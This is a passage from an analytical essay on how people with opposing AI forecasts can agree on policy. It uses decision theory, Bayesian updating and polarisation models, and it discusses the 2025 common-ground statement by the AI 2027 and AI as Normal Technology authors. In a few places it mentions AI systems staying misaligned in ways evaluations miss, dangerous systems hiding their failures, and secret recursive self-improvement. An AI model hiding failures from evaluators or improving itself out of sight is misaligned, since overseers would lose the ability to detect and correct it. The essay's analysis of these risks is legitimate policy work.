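Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test that separates agreements like the duel from more respectable ones. Let f be a policy and g the status quo. The policy passes if everyone it affects prefers f to g on their actual forecasts, and if there is also at least one set of probabilities p₀ for which

Σ p₀(s) uᵢ(f(s)) > Σ p₀(s) uᵢ(g(s)) for every affected person i

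Here s is a way the world might turn out, and uᵢ measures how good person i considers the result. So the policy passes if everyone would still prefer it under some single shared forecast, even one that nobody actually holds.

Their example of a failure is a bet on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a two in three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one in three. Each stakes a dollar and expects to come away with about $1.33. But the bet favors Ann only if the true chance is above a half, and Bill only if it is below.

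In their example of a success, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it works and lose the $1 million investment if it doesn't. She thinks it has a 90% chance but won't risk her own money. She asks Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, to put up the million in return for half the profit. Barry thinks the company has only a 30% chance, but that still gives him an expected gain of

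0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million

Barry would make the deal at any chance above one in six, and Agnes would make it at any chance above zero, because she has nothing to lose. Agnes is much more optimistic than Barry about the company's prospects, but the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. Both would still sign if either adopted the other's forecast.

### Shared values are enough to pass

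Ruth and Tom are more like Agnes and Barry than like Ann and Bill. Any two people who value outcomes the same way will pass the test on any policy they both prefer.

To see why, let d(s) be the amount by which the policy improves on the status quo if the world turns out as s. Because Ruth and Tom have the same values, d(s) is the same for both. Ruth supports the bill on her forecast R, and Tom supports it on his forecast T, so

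Σ R(s) d(s) > 0 and Σ T(s) d(s) > 0

Nothing in the first sum belongs to Ruth except the forecast. If Tom adopted her forecast, he would do the same sum and get the same answer, and the same goes for Ruth if she adopted his. Now take a mixture that gives weight w to Ruth's forecast and 1 − w to Tom's. The expected improvement is

w × Σ R(s) d(s) + (1 − w) × Σ T(s) d(s)

This is an average of two positive numbers, so it is also positive. Both people therefore have reason to support the bill, whether they keep their own forecasts or adopt any mixture of the two.

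In the invented figures from earlier, the bill is worth $9.5 billion after costs on Ruth's forecast and $0.5 billion on Tom's. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives $5 billion. This works only if s describes every fact in dispute, including how much of the risk the reports would remove.

It follows that a policy both sides support can fail the no-betting test only if they disagree about both values and facts. If they agreed about the facts, their shared forecast would be enough for the policy to pass. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe how these two disagreements can cancel out and leave a superficial consensus. They also report a principle that Danan and colleagues proposed in 2016, under which society should respect a unanimous preference when people don't disagree about the value of the relevant outcomes. Ruth and Tom's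 agreement satisfies this principle.

The bill would pass even stricter tests. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a rival proposal by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, who count only probabilities that lie between the parties' actual forecasts. The economist Gayer suggested that a policy must benefit each person under every person's forecast. If two people have the same values and both prefer a policy, it meets both requirements.

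Mongin would still call Ruth and Tom's unanimity spurious, because he counted different probabilities as different reasons. He considered a revised principle that would respect a shared preference only when people agree on both probabilities and values, and he thought even that was open to objections. But his argument against the bridge has little force against Ruth and Tom's agreement, because it relied on the difficulty of choosing between reasons that point in opposite directions. A legislator who shares their values doesn't need to choose, since both forecasts lead to the same vote.

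### A licence that two people want for opposite reasons

An AI policy that fails is easy to invent. Suppose a government proposes to license the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The scheme will either slow progress at the frontier or leave progress unchanged and only shut out new competitors.

A campaigner wants AI to slow down and dislikes monopolies. She scores slower progress at +10 and shutting out rivals at −10, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the scheme will slow progress. An executive at a leading AI company wants to keep moving fast and would be glad to have fewer competitors. He scores slower progress at −10 and shutting out rivals at +10, and he puts the chance of a slowdown at 10%. Their expected scores are

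campaigner: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8

executive: −0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = +8

The campaigner and the executive both enthusiastically support the scheme. But the campaigner has reason to support it only if the chance of a slowdown is above 50%, and the executive only if it is below 50%, so no shared forecast would give both a reason to support it. The table gives the expected score for each combination of forecast and values.

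| Chance that the scheme slows progress | Campaigner's values | Executive's values |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (her forecast) | +8 | −8 |
| 10% (his forecast) | −8 | +8 |

For Ruth and Tom, every cell in such a table would be positive. Here a legislator who accepted the campaigner's forecast would still have to decide whose values to adopt, and Mongin's objection fully applies.

An analyst can detect a disguised bet more quickly, without knowing anyone's forecast, by adding up the parties' gains and losses in each outcome. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a shared forecast can support a policy for everyone if and only if, however the parties are weighted, their weighted gains add up to more than zero in at least one outcome. With equal weights, the campaigner's and the executive's scores add up to zero whatever the licence does, and the two duellists' scores add up to −4 whoever wins, so no shared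 forecast could support either agreement for both parties.

But the analyst needs to know what people value, and the executive has every reason to tell legislators that he wants the licence for safety's sake. Votes won't reveal whether that's true. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that choices alone don't identify a person's beliefs without an untestable assumption about their values. Legislators can at least ask questions that separate beliefs from values, such as whether the executive would still support the scheme if it exempted small companies.

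A policy can also pass the test without being any good. Suppose someone adds a third possible effect of the licence, that officials discover a cure for cancer while reading the applications. The campaigner and the executive both score this at +10 and give it no chance of happening. The scheme now passes, because both would support it under a forecast that made the cure certain. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and said that people who use the test must take care over which outcomes they include. The rival test avoids the problem by allowing only forecasts between those of the parties. Gilboa and colleagues preferred their looser test because when two people disagree, both may be wrong.

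Dietrich's version of the duel exposes a different weakness, although he uses it to make another point. One of the gentlemen is so reckless that he values dying at 0, the same as having no duel, while the other still values dying at −5. If both men thought the cautious man had a 90% chance of winning, he would expect +0.4 and the reckless man would expect +0.1. The duel therefore passes the no-betting test, but that isn't a good reason for a society to allow it. Passing shows only that an agreement doesn't depend on incompatible forecasts, not that anyone's values are sensible or that anyone's forecast is accurate.

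People with vague forecasts can also reach a hollow agreement without disagreeing about the facts. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, two politicians both think the chance of some international development is between 20% and 80%. If it happens, a proposed reform will be worth +30 to the first and −70 to the second. If it doesn't, those values are swapped. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is worth +10 to the first if the chance is 80%, and +10 to the second if it is 20%. Many AI forecasters are very unsure of their own estimates, so this could easily happen to them, but only if their values conflict.

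### What two opposing camps agreed on in 2025

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a real case of agreement between people with opposite forecasts. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team wrote down what they had in common with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts gradual change. Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

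The two camps' long-term forecasts were very far apart. Both used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Before they shortened their forecasts in 2026, the three members of the *AI 2027* team put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

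The two camps' values seem much closer. Both wanted to prevent catastrophes, and both thought it generally good for AI products to spread through the economy. If their values are that close, any specific policy they both prefer will pass the no-betting test. But some of their agreements involve much less disagreement about the facts than others.

They all supported research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. Their shared main reason was that nobody has solved this problem even for current systems. They also all expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They disagreed about how much depends on the research. Narayanan and Kapoor considered alignment helpful but expected other methods of control to help too. The *AI 2027* team thought those methods would fail as AI became increasingly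 superhuman, so they considered alignment extremely important.

The agreement to keep AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions, has a similar basis. Everyone in the group accepted that any current AI system might be misaligned, so it would be unwise to give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. But the *AI 2027* team, who were more worried about AI, were open to handing over important decisions in the future if someone could rigorously show that the systems were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would still do the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it. The two camps' agreement about the AI systems of 2025 therefore might not extend to those of 2035.

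The group also wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe. They wanted independent auditors to test systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. They argued that this openness is useful on many views of the future, even if strong AGI never arrives, and didn't give separate reasons for each camp. For the *AI 2027* team, a further advantage is that outsiders could notice if AI began to improve very quickly.

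Their case for expertise inside government was much the same. Officials who understand AI can test models that affect national security, organise defences that AI companies can't provide by themselves, and react sensibly to surprises. These reasons don't require accepting a particular date for strong AGI. People who are unsure which camp is right have reason to want better information, and so do people who are sure, since they expect it to persuade everyone else.

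The clearest case of agreement despite opposite forecasts concerns a secret "intelligence explosion". AI companies openly plan to automate their own research. The *AI 2027* team expected this to produce a rapid series of improvements, as better AI built still better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent it. They all agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had reason to ask governments to watch for something they didn't expect, because it was a way to find out whether they were wrong. They acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself.

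So most of the common ground didn't test whether people with opposite forecasts can agree. On alignment and critical systems, the two camps largely agreed about the AI that existed at the time. This isn't surprising, since the essay began at a workshop in July 2025 where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and failed to find any.

The essay also doesn't specify how burdensome its proposals would be. An independent audit might take a week or require a permanent office inside the company. In the earlier formula's terms, the two camps agreed that the benefits of transparency are positive but never specified C. The *AI 2027* team might accept a hundred times the burden for transparency that Narayanan and Kapoor would. Their opposite forecasts could matter a great deal more on a bill that imposes a definite burden.

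### Legitimate laws and good reasons

Mongin's argument doesn't imply that companies may ignore the licensing law if the campaigner and the executive get it passed. He distinguished the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. Tactical voters might unanimously elect a president whom some of them consider the worst candidate. Mongin accepted that this result would be legitimate, even though the voters didn't share a preference for that president. He thought spurious unanimity probably does create a problem for democracy, but not one serious enough to call democratic sovereignty into question.

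A vote can therefore give a law authority without being evidence that the law is good, and a legislator who hasn't yet decided how to vote needs that evidence.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argued that the weight of a unanimous preference depends on who will bear the consequences. He described an investment that returns ten times the stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One investor gives the first event a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance, while her partner gives the reverse. Each multiplies the two numbers, gets a 9% chance of success, and doesn't want to invest. But if they averaged their opinions on each event separately, they would get 50% for each and a 25% chance of success, and they would invest.

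Nehring thought that if the two partners are investing their own money and will share the profits equally, they should follow their unanimous preference and turn the investment down. He offered two defences of this. A pluralist can say that rational people may disagree, so nobody has shown either partner to be irrational. A liberal can say that even if one of them is mistaken, people are entitled to make mistakes with their own money.

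Nehring then changed the story to make the two people trustees of a child's fund. Their preferences no longer matter for their own sake, and their opinions are only information about what would be best for the child. The liberal defence fails because a trustee isn't free to make mistakes with someone else's money. The pluralist defence is also much weaker, since the trustees can adopt 25% as the best summary of their joint information without dictating what either should believe. Nehring concluded that unanimity is compelling when people share an interest in the result but weak when they share responsibility for it.

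His example doesn't prove that 25% is the right figure. He pointed out that averaging by the geometric mean instead gives 30% for each event, and so 9% for both happening. But trustees who noticed that they had reached 9% from opposite forecasts would have good reason to discuss those forecasts before turning the investment down.

Legislators who vote on AI are much more like trustees than partners. Most of the people who would suffer from a bad AI law, or from a catastrophe that a good one would have prevented, have no vote in the legislature. Even when AI companies make a voluntary agreement, an accident could hurt many people who never signed it. A unanimous committee should therefore still ask its members why they support the bill.

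### Agreement as evidence

Support from people with incompatible views may be an especially good sign for a policy. If someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who thinks such fears are absurd both find the policy sensible, their agreement can seem to confirm it twice.

Agreement from opposite forecasts counts for something, but less than it may seem to. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that Ruth's forecast about AI is correct, a 50% chance that Tom's is, and a 20% chance that both are wrong. If the bill is worth passing on either forecast, the legislator can be at least 80% confident that it is worth passing. If only Tom's forecast supported the bill, that minimum would be 50%. This advantage explains why people look for policies that make sense on many forecasts.

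But Ruth and Tom's shared support for the bill doesn't make either's forecast more likely to be true. At most one of them is right about the catastrophe, so at least one supports the bill partly because of a mistake. A legislator already certain that Tom was right would learn nothing more about the bill's benefits from Ruth's forecast of catastrophe. Their agreement is better evidence for the modest claim they both accept, that a regulator can't respond to failures nobody has reported.

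It also doesn't help in the remaining 20% of cases. Nehring's numbers are more alarming if they describe a risk. Suppose a new AI system will cause a disaster only if it is capable of causing one and the company's controls fail. Two officials with the same values will approve the system if the chance of disaster is below 10%. One thinks the system is 90% likely to be capable enough and the controls are 10% likely to fail. The other puts those chances at 10% and 90%. Both calculate a 9% risk and approve the system. If each is right about the part they consider 90% likely, the risk is 81%.

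Their approval passes the no-betting test. Every mixture of their two complete forecasts gives a risk of 9%. But their approval could still be mistaken, because the derivation from shared values covers only such mixtures, and the truth may combine one part of her forecast with another part of his.

Unanimous opinions can be evidence for the opposite conclusion. Mongin described an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Suppose 5% of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think there is a 95% chance that the other person drew a black one, which would make the total one, so they will answer "odd". If both people answer "odd", both must have drawn white balls, so the observer should conclude that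 the total is two, which is even.

Something similar could happen if two AI companies each discovered a rare and dangerous fault in their own system, assumed the other's system was fine, and told the government that companies should deal with their own faults privately. A regulator who knew both companies' reasons would realise that the fault was common to the industry and that the policy they wanted was bad. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own, but companies with trade secrets to protect may never have that exchange.

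A shared belief is not always safer than a shared preference. Dietrich calls a unanimous preference "indirectly spurious" if it depends on beliefs that themselves depend on conflicting beliefs. In his example, everyone in a group wants Britain to stay in the European Union because they believe leaving would damage the economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers said so and were telling the truth, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken.

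The common ground of November 2025 includes a belief of this kind. Everyone in the group thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor thought so because they expected that building it would require a long process of trial and feedback in the real world. The *AI 2027* team only barely agreed, because the earliest of their median dates was 2030. They expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI could fully automate AI research. If they saw a sign that this was about to happen, they could move their forecast to before 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor might still wait for evidence from outside the laboratory.

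## How new evidence can break an agreement

Stix and Maas thought incompletely theorized agreements could prove brittle because people who skip the argument about their reasons can't tell which future question will divide them, or whether one side will suddenly withdraw. Stix and Maas thought the danger depends on how much AI and its effects on society will change.

Sunstein considered agreement on particular results an important source of social stability. But he was thinking of judges, and a judge's theory of equality will probably be the same next year, while a forecast about AI can be out of date within months.

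### Two parties and one policy

Tom is no use for showing how evidence breaks an agreement, because no evidence can raise his forecast of catastrophe above zero. Consider instead two parties in a legislature. They value every outcome in the same way, so they disagree only about facts. Each will vote for a policy, P, if

100p + b > 4

Here p is the probability the party assigns to catastrophe, b is the benefit it expects from P against ordinary near-term harms, and 4 is the cost. All the figures are invented.

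Party A gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks P will do nothing about ordinary harms, so its total is 100 × 0.20 + 0, or 20. Party B gives catastrophe a 0.5% chance and expects a near-term benefit of 5, so its total is 100 × 0.005 + 5, or 5.5. Both parties vote for P. Since they have the same values, their agreement passes the no-betting test, but the test applies only to the forecasts they have today.

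To see what happens when the forecasts change, we need a measure of how strong a piece of evidence is. The usual one is the likelihood ratio, which Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe as expressing how much the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. For evidence E about a catastrophe, it is

P(E | a catastrophe is coming) / P(E | no catastrophe is coming)

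A party multiplies its old odds by this ratio to get its new odds. A ratio of 10 is alarming evidence that raises the odds tenfold, and a ratio of 1/10 is equally strong reassurance.

Suppose researchers publish a reassuring result, and both parties agree that it should divide their odds by ten. Party A's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.025, a probability of about 2.4%. P is now worth only 2.4 to Party A, less than it costs, so Party A withdraws. Party B's probability falls to 0.05%, but P's total value to Party B only drops to 5.05, so Party B still supports it.

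If the result is alarming instead, nobody withdraws:

| Evidence | Party A's probability | P's worth to Party A | Party B's probability | P's worth to Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten to one, reassuring | 2.4% | 2.4 | 0.05% | 5.05 |
| None yet | 20% | 20 | 0.5% | 5.5 |
| Ten to one, alarming | 71% | 71 | 4.8% | 9.8 |

Party A initially supported P far more strongly than Party B did, since P was worth 16 to Party A and 1.5 to Party B after subtracting the cost. But only Party A dropped its support after the reassuring result, because everything it hoped to gain depended on one disputed probability.

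Alarming evidence can cause a different problem by leading one party to want a stricter policy. Suppose there is also a stricter policy, Q, which is worth 150p + b and costs 25. Before any evidence arrives, Party A would accept Q but prefers P, by 16 to 5. After the alarming result, it prefers Q by about 82 to 67. Party B thinks Q would do more harm than good, with a net value of about −13. Both parties still think P is better than nothing, but they now disagree about whether it is enough.

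The model also shows exactly where the agreement ends, which Stix and Maas feared nobody would know. Party A gives up on P when its probability estimate falls below 4%, which takes reassuring evidence of more than six to one. It switches to Q when its estimate rises above 42%, which takes alarming evidence of only about 2.9 to one. Party B would also switch to Q at 42%, since the near-term benefit is the same under both policies, but it would need alarming evidence of about 144 to one. If the alarming evidence is between 2.9 and 144 to one, Party A wants Q while Party B still wants P.

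### Why each party expects to win the argument

If the parties know that more evidence is coming, each has reason to think it will help its own case, so they may not worry about the agreement.

Suppose the government plans a safety test that will sound an alarm with probability 0.5 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.05 if it isn't. Party A thinks the alarm will sound with probability

0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14

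If it sounds, Party B's probability will rise to 4.8%. If it doesn't, Party B's probability will fall to about 0.26%. So Party A's expectation of where Party B will end up is

0.14 × 0.048 + 0.86 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.009

which is nearly double Party B's present 0.5%.

Party B does the same calculation about Party A. It thinks the alarm has only about a 5% chance of sounding. If it sounds, Party A's estimate would rise to 71%, and otherwise it would fall to about 12%. On average, Party B expects Party A's estimate to fall from 20% to about 15%.

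Neither party expects its own probability to change on average, because if it did, it should change its mind now. But each expects the other's probability to move towards its own. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that this holds whenever two people start with different beliefs about a question with two possible answers and agree about how the evidence works. The more informative the evidence, the further each expects the other to move. Both also expect the gap between them to shrink. In the example, the gap is 19.5 percentage points today. Party A expects it to average about 19.1 points after the test, and Party B expects about 14.3.

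A party can expect new evidence to favour its view on average, even if it thinks the evidence will probably favour the other party's. Party A gives the alarm an 86% chance of staying silent, and silence would move both parties towards Party B's view. The average favours Party A only because an alarm would move Party B so much.

A run of negative test results can also end the agreement. Suppose the government runs the test once a year and the results are independent. One negative result lowers Party A's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 12%, and a second lowers it to 6.5%, so it still supports P. A third lowers it to 3.5%, and Party A withdraws its support. Party A itself puts the chance of three negative results in a row at 71%, so it can sensibly vote for P while expecting that it will probably want to drop it. If a catastrophe is coming, there is still a one in eight chance that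 all three tests will miss it.

These expectations affect how the parties bargain. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) studies negotiators who are too optimistic about their own bargaining power but learn as they negotiate. Optimism alone doesn't delay a deal, but negotiators who are also learning and patient enough can hold out for a very long time. According to *Bargaining with Optimism*, each waits in the hope that the other will learn and become more reasonable, and they settle once learning has slowed so much that waiting is no longer worthwhile. Legislators who expect an important test result next month might stall for the same reason, although Yildiz's negotiators disagree about their bargaining power rather than about AI.

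Confidence can make a temporary deal easier, though. Party A can accept P this year because it hopes Party B will later agree to Q. Party B can accept P because it hopes Party A will stop asking for anything stricter. Both can sign without giving up these hopes, although they can't both be right.

Each party expects new evidence to change the other's mind, so both are also more willing to support policies that produce it. If P is the fifteen-day reporting duty, the reports play the same role as the alarm. Party A expects them to worry Party B, while Party B expects them to reassure Party A. A reporting law may therefore be unusually easy to agree on, but it may also be unusually likely to break up the coalition that passed it, because it produces evidence about the facts they dispute.

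### What makes an agreement fragile

The effect of new evidence on an agreement depends largely on whether the two sides' reasons rest on the same facts. Suppose each party's reason for supporting P has a 20% chance of collapsing in the next five years. If the reasons rest on separate, independent facts, there is a 64% chance that both survive and a 4% chance that both collapse. If they rest on a single fact, those chances are 80% and 20%. Separate reasons therefore make it less likely that both parties will keep supporting P, but also less likely that both will stop. This makes P less secure if it needs both parties' votes, but more secure if either party has enough seats to keep it in force alone.

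The worst case is when both sides' support depends on the same factual question but they need opposite answers. The campaigner and the executive from the earlier licensing example both want the scheme, she because she is 90% sure it will slow AI progress and he because he is 90% sure it won't. Evidence that favors either answer by more than nine to one will turn one of them against the scheme. If they find out for certain what it does, one of them will regret supporting it. Party A and Party B don't have this problem. If a catastrophe is coming, and P also does the near-term good that Party B expects, both can be pleased that they voted for P.

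An agreement is also more fragile if one side is close to the point where it would change its mind. The right way to measure this is by the strength of evidence needed, and it has little to do with enthusiasm. Write V for the value that multiplies p (100 in the case of P) and C for the cost. A party supports the policy while its probability is above

p* = (C − b) / V

and the reassuring evidence that would make it leave has a strength of

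[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [p* / (1 − p*)]

For Party A, this point is 0.25 divided by 0.0417, or 6. Party B has no such point because its near-term benefit of 5 already exceeds the cost, so no reassurance about catastrophe will make it leave.

Party B, by contrast, would withdraw if an audit found that the near-term benefit was 3 instead of 5, because its total would drop to 3.5. Party A would have no reason to change its position, since it never expected any near-term benefit. Predicting how long the coalition will last therefore requires tracking accident figures as well as forecasts of catastrophe.

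Finally, evidence can bring in new supporters. A hypothetical Party C gives catastrophe a 2% chance and expects no near-term benefit. P is worth 2 to Party C, so it votes against. The alarming result raises its probability to 17%, which makes P worth 17, so it joins.

Reassuring evidence can also attract supporters. Suppose Party D shares all of Party B's forecasts but adds 2 to the cost of P, because it fears that P is a first step towards Q. It opposes P, which it thinks is worth 5.5 and costs 6. After the reassuring result, even Party A thinks Q would be a waste of money, so Party D no longer fears that P will lead to Q. For Party D, P now costs 4 and is worth 5.05, so it votes for P. If Party D has as many seats as Party A, its votes replace Party A's and the law stays.

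### Whether evidence brings people together in the end

Perhaps such agreements are fragile only temporarily. If evidence keeps arriving, the two sides might eventually make the same forecast and no longer need an agreement that leaves the forecast open.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a famous theorem in support of this hope. Two people start with different probabilities, watch the same endless stream of observations and update correctly. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If neither rules out anything that the other considers possible, both can be certain that

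dₙ → 0 as n → ∞

According to Parmigiani's (2012) summary of the result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, rational people who aren't too opinionated will agree if they have enough data in common. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, explain that the theorem has appealed to philosophers because, when critics complain that Bayesian probabilities are subjective, defenders can use it to reply that the subjectivity diminishes as shared evidence accumulates.

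Mathematicians call the condition about not ruling things out absolute continuity. Stewart and Nielsen report that Kalai and Lehrer later proved that opinions aren't guaranteed to merge without it, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) reaches essentially the same conclusion. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) criticises the condition as restrictive.

Ruth and Tom show what happens when only one side meets this condition. Suppose they would make the same predictions about a safe world, and enough observations would reveal whether theirs is safe. Ruth gives catastrophe a 10% chance and Tom gives it none. Tom is then certain that Ruth will come to agree with him. Ruth sees a 90% chance of coming to agree with Tom, and a 10% chance of becoming sure of the danger while he never changes his mind. Nielsen and Stewart proved more generally that, under a weaker condition than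 Blackwell and Dubins used, a rational person need not be certain that she and another person will reach agreement, but she must be certain that they will either agree or polarise.

Merging can also be very slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people who watch tosses of the same biased coin. At first, one expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. The gap between them, dₙ, can't exceed 1, and it still averages 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Nobody will have 2,000 comparable observations of what happens when a society builds strong AI. The gap can also widen before it closes. In another of QuantEcon's examples, both people should expect the first observation to increase dₙ, even though the second will reveal the truth and end the disagreement.

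Something similar happens to Party A and Party B. Suppose the annual alarm sounds three years running, each time with a strength of ten to one:

| Alarms so far | Party A's probability | Party B's probability | What each party prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.5% | Both prefer P |
| 1 | 71% | 4.8% | Party A prefers Q, Party B prefers P |
| 2 | 96% | 33% | Party A prefers Q, Party B prefers P |
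| 3 | 99.6% | 83% | Both prefer Q |

The parties agree at the start and at the end but argue about Q in between. If the danger is real, that may be when they need to act.

If the evidence is reassuring, merging doesn't restore agreement on P, even though both parties' probabilities of catastrophe approach zero as the evidence accumulates. Party A then has no reason to support P, while Party B still does because of the near-term benefit. The parties end up disagreeing about a policy they both supported when their forecasts were far apart. Only evidence about ordinary harms could settle the remaining dispute.

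### Evidence that drives people apart

When two parties agree about what a piece of evidence means, it always moves their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they are. If they disagree about what it means, the same report can push them in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens exactly when the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 1 for the person who is already more worried and below 1 for the other.

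If companies report no serious failures for a year, Party A and Party B could draw opposite conclusions. Party B thinks a quiet year is twice as likely if AI is safe as it is if a catastrophe is coming. Party A suspects that dangerous systems are better at hiding their failures, and thinks a quiet year is one and a half times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Both can follow the rules of probability and still move further apart, with Party A's probability of catastrophe rising from 20% to 27% and Party B's falling from 0.5% to 0.25%.

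Even a useless test can turn agreement into disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart give a coin-toss example that can be adapted to AI. One official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, and another thinks there is a 90% chance. Both regard the company's safety test as no better than a coin toss, so they agree that its verdict has a 50% chance of being correct. The test then finds that the system is dangerous. This tells them nothing about the system, but the first official now thinks there is a 10% chance that the verdict is correct, and the second thinks there is a 90% chance. If the test had found the system safe, these two figures would have been reversed.

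Disagreements like these can last. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) found that rational people can stay divided despite plenty of public information if they are unsure, and disagree, about how biased it is. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) describes a related result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz: even slight uncertainty about likelihoods can leave people far apart after endless evidence. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, since much of the evidence comes from companies with a financial interest in how people interpret it.

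Danenberg also shows how people who interpret a piece of evidence in the same way can polarise on two questions at once. The two factual disputes about AI, over how soon very capable systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be, make a good illustration. Suppose that a sceptic gives these probabilities:

- AI arrives late and is safe: 3/8
- AI arrives late and is dangerous: 1/4
- AI arrives soon and is safe: 1/4
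- AI arrives soon and is dangerous: 1/8

Suppose a sceptic gives a 1/8 chance that AI arrives soon and is dangerous, a 3/8 chance that it arrives late and is safe, and a 1/4 chance to each of the mixed cases, soon but safe and late but dangerous. A worrier swaps the first two figures. The sceptic therefore gives a 3/8 chance that AI arrives soon and the same chance that it is dangerous, while the worrier gives each a 5/8 chance. Then both learn that the mixed cases are impossible. The sceptic's figure for each question falls to 1/4 and the worrier's rises to 3/4, so each becomes more confident in their original view of both. If later evidence only confirms that the two questions are linked, without showing which of the remaining cases is true, they will stay that far apart.

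The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins doesn't rule this out, because it covers only events that the observations will eventually settle. For AI, the observation that would settle the disagreement may be the catastrophe itself.

### Why a broken agreement may not be a failure

The strength of the fragility argument depends partly on what these agreements are compared with, because moral views change too. The 100 in the formula is a judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be. If Party A's members came to think it less than a fifth as bad, they would abandon P even if their forecast stayed the same. Danenberg cites a 2023 Gallup study of attitudes on 24 issues, which found that the gaps between American parties had persisted or widened on every one. Views on such issues usually mix facts and values, so we can't tell from the study which changes faster, but it doesn't support the idea that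 agreements about values are safe.

A more plausible difference is that evidence can arrive all at once. A single test result can reach every legislator and change many forecasts within a day, whereas changes in values usually spread from person to person over years. But a party can often say beforehand what sort of test result would change its forecast, while few people could say what argument would change their view of equality.

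Evidence can also strengthen an agreement, as the alarming result did for P even though it divided the parties over Q. Before the result, catastrophe contributed only 0.5 to Party B's total, and the party would have withdrawn if the near-term benefit had disappeared. Afterwards, catastrophe contributes 4.8, which is more than P costs, so Party B would support P even if P did nothing about ordinary harms. The two parties still have very different forecasts, but the risk of catastrophe is now enough reason for each of them to support P.

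Sometimes a party should leave the agreement. Once Party A's probability has fallen to 2.4%, it would be giving up 4 for something it thinks is worth 2.4. If the evidence is good and Party A is right that P does nothing about ordinary harms, the public is better off without the policy. A coalition that no evidence could break would be a bad sign, because either the policy was worth having whatever the facts or its supporters had stopped considering the facts.

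Party A may still have reason to keep P after its total drops below 4. Suppose half of the cost went on setting up the system, and keeping it going will cost only 2. The setup money can't be recovered, so at a total of 2.4 Party A should want to keep P, even though it would no longer vote to create it. Party A might also change its mind again. After three years without an alarm, Party A's estimate is 3.5%, but an alarm in the fourth year would raise it to 27%. If Party A had already helped to repeal P, bringing it back would mean paying for the setup again and persuading Party B to start over.

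## How far the AI dispute is factual, and whether evidence moves it

In the model, Party A and Party B disagree only about facts, and both revise their forecasts as soon as new evidence comes in. Real people may disagree about AI partly because they care about different things, and they may keep the same forecasts despite years of new evidence. In that case, an agreement between them would be more stable than the model implies.

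In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The project is old for this field, since it began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, but it is an unusually detailed record of well-informed people on both sides arguing at length.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer together.

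The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI. The institute found them mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The other 11 participants, the "sceptics", were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had previously given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100.

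The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year.

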